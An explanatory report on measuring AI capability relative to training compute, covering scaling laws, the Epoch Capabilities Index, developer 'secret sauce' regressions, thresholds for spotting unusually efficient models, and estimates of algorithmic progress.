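# Adjusting AI capability and risk measurements for training compute and model size

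## What does it mean to adjust an AI capability score for compute?

Researchers usually measure an AI model's capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored from 0 to 100%. The score reflects the model's absolute capability, meaning what it can do regardless of how much computation was used to train or run it. Adjusting the score for compute means comparing it with what models trained with the same amount of computation typically achieve. The adjusted figure is called the model's compute-relative capability. It can be high for a small model with a middling score, if models trained with similar compute usually do much worse. A model at the top of every leaderboard may be there mostly because its developer used more compute than anyone else.

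To make the adjustment, an analyst needs a count of the computation behind each model and a curve that links computation to scores.

### Counting training compute

Most of the models in question are large language models, which developers train to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A model's parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and "model size" here means the number of parameters. Training software runs text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this across all the training data, which can be trillions of tokens for recent models.

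Training a model takes arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind used in training. (FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip.) A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used over the whole training run. It does not include inference compute, the computation a trained model uses when it answers or acts.

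A rule of thumb gives the total from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explained where the six comes from in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For each token that passes through the model, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working backward through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP, bringing the total to 6. The rule ignores some smaller amounts of computation, such as the extra needed for longer passages of text, but these are a minor share of the total in large models.

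A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has an estimated training compute of 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A model twice that size, trained on half as many tokens, would have the same training compute, so adjusting for compute is different from adjusting for model size.

Developers often don't disclose one or both of these numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the research organization's documentation for its database of AI models, says that training compute frequently has to be estimated. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the European Commission's science service, calls the two main methods hardware-based and parameter-based. The first starts from the chips used and how long they ran, and the second from the formula above. Neither is exact, and the parameter-based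 method is harder to apply to complex model designs.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error or score from its size, data or training compute. For language models, the standard measure of error is the loss, which is higher when the model assigns less probability to the token that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss follows a power law in each of parameters, data and compute. When compute was well allocated, the exponent was about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the same result by saying that doubling a model's size or its data lowers the loss by only a few percent.

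Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revised the advice on how to divide a given budget. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any increase on size: for ten times the compute, a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted the loss as

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

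where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model and the third the penalty for finite training. The fits implied that size and data should grow in about equal proportion.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" then tested the claim at large scale by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as an existing one, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. On a chart of score against training compute, Chinchilla would sit directly above Gopher,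 and a compute adjustment should pick up that kind of gap.

Chinchilla's ratio was 20 tokens per parameter, while the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example has over 200. A developer may accept a ratio that high because a smaller model is cheaper to run, which saves money with every use. But such a model will probably score a little lower than the best possible model with the same training compute, so it can look slightly inefficient by this measure and still be a sensible product.

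### From loss to benchmark scores

People assessing risk are less interested in a model's loss than in whether it can write working code or answer questions about virology. Benchmark scores have a floor and a ceiling, so they do not follow a simple power law. Plotted against the logarithm of training compute, they tend to form an S-curve that is flat while the model scores near chance, steep in the middle, and flat again once it answers nearly every question correctly.

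A change of units makes most of the S straight. The odds of a correct answer are the share right divided by the share wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln(p / (1 − p)). A score of 50% has log-odds of zero. If each tenfold increase in compute adds a constant 0.8 to the log-odds, the effect on the score itself depends heavily on the starting point:

| Score before | Log-odds before | Score after ten times the compute |
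|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.94 | 10% |
| 25% | −1.10 | 43% |
| 50% | 0 | 69% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 95% |

Someone looking only at percentages might think that compute had stopped mattering for the last model. In log-odds it helped all four equally.

The figure of 0.8 is realistic. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated 0.79 from 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, after allowing for release period and developer. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also finds a saturating S-curve when it looks at the upper edge of what developers have achieved at each level of compute, rather than the average.

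Under controlled conditions, the curve relating compute to scores can be quite reliable. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted a curve to small training runs and predicted the benchmark accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error below 3 percentage points. The fit excluded every run scoring within 5 points of random guessing, since scores that close to chance are mostly noise. A common alternative is to predict the loss from compute and then the score from the loss, but in tests reported in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), even small errors in the predicted loss made the predicted scores unreliable.

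Comparing models from different developers is harder. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 models from 21 families, a family being a set of models of different sizes built by the same recipe. Within a family, capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. The relationship differed between families because some recipes produced more capability from the same compute. These differences make scores harder to forecast from compute, but they also help identify unusually efficient models.

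### An absolute measure: the Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark measures long-term progress poorly. Old models all score near zero on a hard test and new models all score near 100% on an easy one, so the scores can't be used to tell the models in either group apart. To address this, Epoch AI created the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into a single capability score, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

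The method, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first set out, borrows from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who sat different papers. Each model has one unknown number, its capability. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty and a slope. The formula connecting them is

score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where the sigmoid is the S-shaped function that turns log-odds back into a percentage. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4: WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21. As a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on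 ARC-AGI.

Software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the recorded scores. This works because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, so two models that never took the same test can still be compared through a chain of models with tests in common. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, where benchmarks are most informative.

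The resulting scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked second among 151 models at its release in December 2025. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* entry listed it as 44th of 242, with a score of 155 compared with 173 for the best model.

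Epoch calculates the ECI without using a model's training compute, release date or developer. Two models with the same benchmark scores would therefore get the same ECI, even if one was trained on a university cluster and the other in the world's largest data center. This makes the ECI an absolute measure, but it can also be the starting point for a relative one, because an analyst can compare it with compute without circular reasoning. Ho and colleagues did this with the equation capability = k × log(compute) + b, where k is the gain from more compute and b reflects the quality of the training method.

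Reducing a model to one number loses some information, though perhaps less than one would think. Ruan and colleagues found that a single underlying dimension accounted for nearly 80% of the variation across the benchmarks they used. The remaining variation can still matter. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability implied on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. The index is also affected by problems with its benchmarks, including developers' habit of optimizing for them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee. Calling a score "absolute" means only that it isn't adjusted for compute, not that it captures everything a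 model can do.

### One comparison, both ways

Suppose model A used 10^25 FLOP of training compute and scores 60% on a benchmark. Model B used 10^24 FLOP, a tenth as much, and scores 55%. In absolute capability, A is ahead by 5 percentage points.

For the relative view, assume that A is a typical model for its compute and that ten times the compute adds 0.8 log-odds on this benchmark. A's score of 60% is 0.41 in log-odds. A typical model with B's compute, a tenth of A's, should be 0.8 lower, at −0.39, or a score of about 40%. B scored 55%, or 0.20 in log-odds. B's residual, the gap between its actual and predicted scores, is 15 percentage points, or about 0.60 log-odds.

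A residual of 0.60 log-odds means little to most people, so analysts restate it as a compute multiplier: how many times more training compute an average model would need to reach the same score. Mertens and colleagues use the conversion

multiplier = 10^(residual / slope)

where the slope is now the log-odds gained per tenfold increase in compute. For B that is 10^(0.60 / 0.8), or about 5.5. B performs like an average model trained with 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP. An earlier version of the same idea appears in the work of Ruan and colleagues, who took Meta's Llama-2 family as their yardstick and asked how many FLOP a Llama-2 model would need to match each of the others. So A is the more capable model and B is the surprise.

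The multiplier is uncertain because it depends on the compute estimate, the slope and the baseline. It is inversely proportional to the compute estimate, so if B used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, its multiplier falls by half, to about 2.8. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models by training compute, they got a slope of about 1.1 for the smaller half and 0.47 for the larger half, which would give B a multiplier of 6.5 or 3.6, respectively. B's multiplier can also be high simply because A, the baseline, scored poorly for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. A serious analysis therefore fits the curve to many models instead of drawing it through one. Even then, a large residual shows only that something other than the counted compute raised the score. The cause might be a better method, better data or an error in the compute count.

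### Why an assessor might want each number

Absolute capability is the relevant quantity for judging what harm a model could do today. Two equally capable models give the same help with a cyberattack, even if one took 10^24 FLOP to train and the other 10^26. Suppose that models become dangerous at around 58% on the benchmark above. Then A needs safeguards and B, for now, may not, regardless of B's efficiency.

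Adjusting for compute does change the outlook. If others can reproduce whatever made B efficient, a score of 60% will require about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25, which puts it within reach of developers with less than a fifth of A's compute budget. Mertens and colleagues warn that efficiency gains make existing capabilities cheaper for everyone, including malicious actors, though not necessarily the most advanced capabilities. If B's developer obtained as much compute as A used and kept its present advantage, it could be expected to reach about 73%. This estimate is much less certain than the first, since an advantage at one scale may shrink at another.

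The relative view also helps to explain changes in the pace of progress. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among models without that feature, the rate was 6 points a year. A trend in absolute scores can show such a speed-up, but not very reliably. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the cases where the pace had not changed. Absolute scores alone don't show whether developers were spending more or had found better methods, so Epoch AI adds data on training compute to separate the two. The distinction matters for future progress because growth that depends on ever larger training runs slows when money or chips run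 short, while better methods can keep raising scores on existing hardware.

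## How are unusually efficient models identified?

To identify an unusually efficient model, an analyst has to know how well models usually perform for a given amount of training compute. Outsiders can estimate this only by comparing many published models, which differ in far more than compute. A developer can train a series of small models and predict the performance of a larger one built the same way. This prediction is much more precise, but outsiders rarely see it.

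### Separating compute from everything else

Mertens and colleagues compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most came from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). For each one they took the MMLU-Pro score, corrected it for random guessing, and converted it to log-odds. They calculated training compute from parameters and tokens, and then ran a regression, which finds the numbers that make an equation fit all the models as closely as possible:

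log-odds of score = constant + slope × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The slope, 0.789, is the gain in log-odds from ten times the compute. All models released in the same period share a period effect, which captures methods that spread across the whole field. There are three periods, and the effect is measured relative to the first (October 2022 to September 2023). Models from the same major developer share a developer effect, which Mertens and colleagues call the "secret sauce". They estimate it separately for ten major developers, relative to a group of small developers. The residual is whatever remains, and it is specific to the individual model.

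For example, the constant is −21.10, the effect of the last period is 0.692 and Meta's effect is 0.535. A Meta model released in late 2024 with 10^24 FLOP of training compute would have predicted log-odds of

−21.10 + 0.789 × 24 + 0.692 + 0.535 = −0.94

or a score of 28%. If it actually scored 45%, its log-odds would be −0.20 and its residual 0.74. This residual is narrower than a plain comparison with other models of the same compute, because it leaves out any advantage that all of Meta's models share.

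The equation assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale, as if it multiplied compute by a fixed number. Mertens and colleagues found that the slope rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also found a much flatter slope among large models, which is harder to reconcile with a single line.

### Developer effects as compute multipliers

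The formula for turning a residual into a compute multiplier, 10^(residual / slope), also works for these effects. Microsoft's effect is 1.407 and the slope is 0.789, so the multiplier is 10^(1.407 / 0.789), or about 60. This means Microsoft's models score as though they had about 60 times the compute of a small developer's models from the same period. DeepSeek's effect of 0.282 gives a multiplier of about 2.3, with a standard error on the effect (a measure of how far the estimate might be off by chance) of 0.224. Analysts usually treat an effect as different from zero only if it is at least about twice its standard error, and DeepSeek's is only 1.3 times its standard error.

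| Developer | Effect (log-odds) | Standard error | Compute multiplier | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60 | 37 to 99 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2 | 2.0 to 19 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8 | 1.0 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8.2 |

The ranges, which the study does not report, come from applying the formula to each effect plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the slope held at 0.789. OpenAI's range is so wide that it provides almost no information, probably because its models are far larger than those of the small developers they are measured against. A small error in the slope produces a large error in the line at that size. This is unfortunate because whether a leading company has better methods is one of the main things an outsider would like to know.

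Microsoft's lead also depends on model scale. In the full sample, its multiplier is about 27 times DeepSeek's. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median compute, their coefficients imply a ratio of about 20 below the median and only 1.3 above it. The figure of 60 is therefore best read as describing Microsoft's small models, some of which were trained partly on text generated by other models.

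DeepSeek's low multiplier may partly result from how its compute was counted. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The rule of six should include only the parameters in use, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for 14.8 trillion training tokens. Mertens and colleagues list the model at 10^25.8, or roughly 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the result for all 671 billion parameters. If they counted all the parameters, they overstated the model's compute 18-fold and understated its efficiency by the same factor.

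### What drives the scores

Across all 809 models, compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores, developer effects for roughly 18%, and shared progress for only a few percent. Almost half remained in the residuals. Shared progress still had a sizable effect over time, since matching a late-2024 score with early-2023 methods would have taken 7.5 times as much compute.

Compute mattered much more at the frontier. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%. The best in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85% with about 5,000 times the training compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of frontier performance to compute. They estimate that the extra compute alone should have added 2.9 log-odds, but the two models differ by only 2.5, so GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute, date and developer would predict.

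OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. For it and 15 other models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from LifeArchitect.AI, a third-party website, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. When they repeated the analysis without those models, DeepSeek V3 became the best late model, and compute was still the largest contributor, at 1.5 log-odds compared with 0.7 for shared progress. But this check uses the 10^25.8 figure for DeepSeek V3. If only the active parameters are counted, compute would contribute about 0.5 log-odds, less than shared progress. Scale may well drive the frontier, since spending on compute grew enormously, but the "80 to 90%" figure is much less reliable than it looks.

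Below the frontier, Mertens and colleagues looked for the least compute that achieved a modest score, set at 15% after correcting for guessing. Google's Flan-UL2 reached it with 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did so with 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. When they included small developers, the reduction was about 8,000-fold. Both figures depend on the most extreme models in the sample. Adding hundreds of models from small developers makes a more extreme one likely even if typical efficiency hasn't changed, and a model whose compute someone has undercounted is especially likely to appear extreme. The 7.5-fold figure is a better guide to what an ordinary developer gained.

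The study also finds large differences within companies. Among the major developers' models, after controlling for developer and release period, the model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as efficiently as the one at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues suggest experimentation, specialization and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) as reasons. Learning from a stronger teacher model or training aimed at the test could also produce such differences.

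Their data have some important gaps. They excluded reasoning models, which now dominate the frontier, because training compute doesn't capture the computation these models use while answering. They also relied mainly on one benchmark. Repeating the analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, led to similar conclusions but different magnitudes: an 11-fold gain from shared progress and a 186-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Many of the leaderboard entries are fine-tuned versions of the same base models. The 770 entries come from 211 base models, and each entry was assigned its base model's training tokens. Differences between entries with the same base model therefore reflect changes made after that training, which the compute figure mostly excludes.

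### How large must a residual be to count as surprising?

Mertens and colleagues don't set a threshold for a surprising model, but the 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles allows a rough estimate. If the residuals are normally distributed on a log scale, those percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart. Since 41 is 10^1.61, one standard deviation is 1.61 / 2.56 = 0.63 powers of ten, or a factor of about 4.3. Two standard deviations, a common minimum for calling something unusual, is a factor of about 18.

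| Apparent efficiency gain | Standard deviations | Share of ordinary models that look at least this good | Models needed to reach two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.8 | 22% | 7 |
| 5 times | 1.1 | 13% | 4 |
| 10 times | 1.6 | 6% | 2 |
| 18 times | 2.0 | 2% | 1 |

A real threefold or fivefold gain in a single model would be indistinguishable from this noise. The invented Meta model above has a residual of 0.74 and a multiplier of nearly 9, yet it is only 1.5 standard deviations from the average. A model predicted to score 50% would have to score about 73% to reach two standard deviations. On MATH Level 5, where the spread is wider, reaching two standard deviations would take a multiplier of about 59.

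An analyst who searches for the most efficient model needs an even higher threshold than one who tests a model chosen in advance. Among the 122 models from major developers in the sample, the top one should appear about 40 times as efficient as expected even if none is unusual.

Averaging over several models makes unusual efficiency easier to detect, as the table's last column shows. If a developer used a method worth a factor of five in four models, the models' average residual would reach two standard deviations, provided the errors were independent. But releasing four models takes time, and if the developer kept using the method, the regression's developer effect would begin to include the gain.

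These figures assume that the residuals are normally distributed, which the study doesn't test. If extreme residuals are more common than a normal distribution implies, the threshold should be higher. Some of the spread described as "noise" also reflects real differences in efficiency. A model with a multiplier of 10 may really be that efficient, but it wouldn't be evidence of anything new, because about one model in 17 already appears that efficient.

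Another approach compares a new model with the best that others have achieved at the same compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* fits a curve that 98% of models should fall below. At 10^24 FLOP, the curve is at 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Level 5. One model above the curve means little, since 2% of models should be there anyway, but a better training recipe would raise that share over time. On four of six benchmarks, when a curve fitted to one period was applied to the next, the share of models above it differed from the expected 2% by less than 2 percentage points. On MATH Level 5, newer models kept scoring above the curve. This method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it can detect a new recipe only after several models have used it.

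A simple plot of benchmark scores against training compute can also reveal some unusually efficient models. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (2025) found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rise by around 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute once models pass 10^24 FLOP. Newer models such as Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 did better than older ones with similar compute. The chart leaves out many top performers, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. Outsiders can't calculate a residual for a model whose developer keeps its compute secret, and those are often the models of most interest.

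### Predicting one model from smaller versions of it

Much of the scatter disappears among models that share a training recipe. When Ruan and colleagues fitted a separate line to each model family, compute explained over 90% of the variation in their main measure of capability. The regression by Mertens and colleagues explained 53% of the variation in scores, even with period and developer effects. This comparison somewhat favors the family lines, because a family may have only three to five models and a line through so few points tends to fit well. Ruan and colleagues called their approach observational scaling laws because it uses published models instead of new training runs. They could also predict GPT-4's performance on tasks requiring several steps of action from its scores on simpler benchmarks, using a relationship fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5. *A Latent Variable Framework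 for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* extends this approach into a fuller statistical model, again with separate terms for each family.

A developer can go further and control the whole experiment. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early public example. OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a curve of the form loss = a × compute^b + c. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used the curve to predict the model's final loss very accurately. It also used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. OpenAI did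 not disclose GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders could see that the forecast had worked but not whether the model was efficient.

More recent work is easier to check. Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, built the Delphi series of models with training compute from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP and published its forecast of the largest model's loss in advance. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and required a 300th of the compute of the run it predicted. With the exponent of about 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, a 0.2% error in loss corresponds to an error of about 4% in compute, or somewhat more when the loss is close to its floor. The equivalent figure for the outside comparison was a factor of 4.3. The two aren't strictly comparable, because loss is easier to predict than a benchmark score. Still, with an error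 of a few percent, even a 1.5-fold efficiency gain would be obvious.

That precision takes some skill in choosing the curve. *Meta Models* (2026) reports a separate check on seven Delphi runs larger than those used for fitting. Marin's forecasts were off by 0.018 in loss on average. A standard formula of the kind Hoffmann and colleagues used, fitted to the smaller runs, was off by 0.149, about eight times as much.

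Developers use the same technique to decide which changes to adopt. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a "scaling ladder", a series of models of increasing size that share a design. The company fits a curve to the ladder, makes one change, trains again, and calculates

efficiency gain = compute the old design would need for the new loss / compute the new design used

This is a compute multiplier measured under controlled conditions. One alternative design had a gain of 1.03 and another 0.94, differences too small for an outside comparison to detect. Increasing the number of experts (the interchangeable parts of a mixture-of-experts model) from 256 to 1,024 gave a gain of about 1.35. Microsoft AI repeats each test at several sizes because benefits often shrink as compute grows. *LeRoPE* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which, at 2.5 billion parameters, the usual way of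 tracking word order needed 3.4% more compute to match a new one. The researchers trained each of their larger models only once, so part of this small difference could be luck.

### Forecasting benchmark scores

Microsoft AI relies on loss for these decisions because benchmark scores can change for trivial reasons. A small model may work out the right answer to a math problem but fail to put it in the required box, or it may answer incorrectly because of the type of line break in the question. Risk assessors still need forecasts of benchmark scores.

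Multiple-choice scores are also much less predictable than the probability a model gives to the correct answer, because they depend on the probability it gives to the wrong options too (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024). *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on the relationship between loss and benchmark performance and found a close fit to a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely.

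Scores on difficult benchmarks are especially hard to forecast because small models score near zero, which leaves no trend to extend. The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. *Hinted Scaling Laws* fitted a standard curve to models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP, and the curve predicted a score 13 points too low. Including models with up to 10^22 FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. A developer that trusted this curve would have mistaken the largest model for a breakthrough when it was an ordinary member of its family.

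The proposed remedy is to make the test easier by varying amounts, so that even weak models get some answers right. The researchers give the model part of a worked solution or let a stronger model influence its choice of words. They then fit one S-curve to the scores, with compute and the amount of help as inputs, and use it to predict how a large model would score with no help. For the Delphi model, the forecast from runs of up to 10^20 FLOP was within 3 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

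*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a small neural network on the histories of published models to predict how a model's accuracy will develop. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-curve. But the network uses a model's earlier scores to predict its later ones, which is easier than predicting a new model's accuracy from much smaller models.

Even with an error of around 4 points, the forecasts can detect much smaller differences than the outside comparison, where a model predicted to score 50% would need 73% to stand out. But they don't cover what happens after the main training run, when developers train models further to follow instructions and to reason. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* finds that models without this extra training already come close to the best scores achieved with it on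 knowledge tests, but fall far short on math. A developer could therefore predict the results of the main run almost perfectly and still be surprised by the finished model's mathematical ability.

A model can also be unusually efficient even if its developer forecast its performance correctly. If a developer finds a recipe five times as efficient as everyone else's, its small models will have the advantage too, and the large one will perform as the curve predicts. The developer will have noticed the gain months earlier, when the small models beat those built with the old recipe. An outside analyst would see only one more model with a multiplier of about 5, like 13% of the others. An outsider would need the results from the small models to catch such a gain early.

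## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

Whether a fivefold gain in efficiency is surprising depends on how long it took. A model five times as efficient as last year's is slightly ahead of the trend if the field's efficiency triples every year, but behind it if efficiency rises tenfold. Researchers use the term "algorithmic progress" for the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability, whether it comes from better algorithms or better data. Published estimates range from about 1.6x to 60x a year, partly because of measurement error and partly because researchers use the term for several different quantities.

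### The eight-month halving time

The most quoted estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Each evaluation measured how well a model predicted the text in one of two standard collections. The paper fitted a scaling law that also let efficiency grow exponentially with time. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of error halved about every eight months, so it fell by a factor of about three each year.

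The published version gives a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, equivalent to a fall in required compute of between 64x and 1.5x a year. Image recognition seems to have improved at a similar pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a halving time of 9 months for a standard image-classification test, with an interval of 4 to 25 months.

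The interval is wide partly because compute and methods improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Epoch AI attributes 60 to 95% of the performance gains in this dataset to more compute and training data, and the rest to new algorithms. The fitted equation also assumes that all developers are equally good at any given date. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, called this assumption clearly false in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI. He cited a critique by the researcher Parker Whitfill, which implies that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

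The study also covers only pretraining, the main training run. It leaves out post-training, the further training that follows, which has produced some of the largest recent gains.

### Reading progress from capability scores

In the 2025 "Rosetta Stone" paper, Ho and colleagues measured progress in capability instead of prediction error. In their equation, capability = k × ln(compute) + b, k represents the gain from more compute and b represents the quality of the training method. They estimated k from three families of Meta models (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), because differences in capability within a family should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168.

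With k fixed, every other model's b can be calculated from its capability and compute. Among models at the capability frontier, excluding distilled ones (those trained on the outputs of a stronger model), b rose by 0.297 a year. At constant capability, that rise allows ln(compute) to fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

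A rough check supports this arithmetic. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year on the paper's scale, so better methods would account for slightly more than half of the rise. Compute would have to grow about 4.5x a year to account for the rest, which is close to the 5x a year that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives for frontier training compute.

The result depends heavily on k, however, and the three families disagree about it:

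| Family used to find k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute, most capable models (95% range) | Yearly fall in compute, models with the best b (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x (2x to 10x) | 8x (6x to 10x) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x (1x to 10x) | 4x (3x to 6x) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x (7x to 50x) | 30x (20x to 40x) |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6x | 9x |

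A low k raises the estimate for two reasons. Compute explains less of the rise in capability, so more of the rise is attributed to b, and each unit of b is equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 has such a low k. They are suspicious of it but saw no strong reason to leave it out. The central figure of 6x therefore averages over model families whose estimates differ by a factor of five, and it is based on just 12 models.

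The last column tracks the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not they were the most capable. Progress among these models was faster, at about 9x a year. This rate is the fairer standard for a model thought to be unusually efficient, although undercounted compute can inflate b.

Both figures, like Mertens and colleagues' regression, depend on the assumption that a better method helps equally at every scale, raising b without changing k. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong, but they had too little data to test it.

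### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find out which inventions produced the gains of 2012 to 2023. The 2024 study had put those gains at roughly 22,000x in total. Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, in which a researcher removes or replaces one component of a model and measures how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same error.

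The gains were small in a model with 3.6 million parameters. A newer way of tracking word order cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function (the simple operation applied inside each layer) by 1.17, and a better optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters during training) by 1.67. Changing how the learning rate falls during training made almost no difference.

Four changes have been made since 2017 to the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. If their separate gains had multiplied, they would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together, so a tester would give the modern engine too much credit.

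Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, this time training both at a range of sizes. Above a floor of 1.9, the loss fell as compute^−0.093 for the Transformer and compute^−0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage, meaning how many times less compute it needs to reach the same loss, therefore grows as roughly compute^0.28 (1 − 0.067/0.093 is 0.28), nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. They estimate an advantage of 7.9x in small runs, about 77x at the compute levels of 2017, and 352x at those of 2023, around 10^22 FLOP (including a correction for how developers then divided their compute).

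That correction applies to the other gain that grew with scale, the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on balancing model size and data to that of Hoffmann and colleagues. The two recommendations perform about equally well in the range Kaplan and colleagues tested but diverge at larger scales. By 2023 the switch gave a 3.7x gain, assuming developers had been following the earlier advice.

Multiplying the factors for the two scale-dependent changes by 2.6x for everything else gives a total of about 3,360x. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

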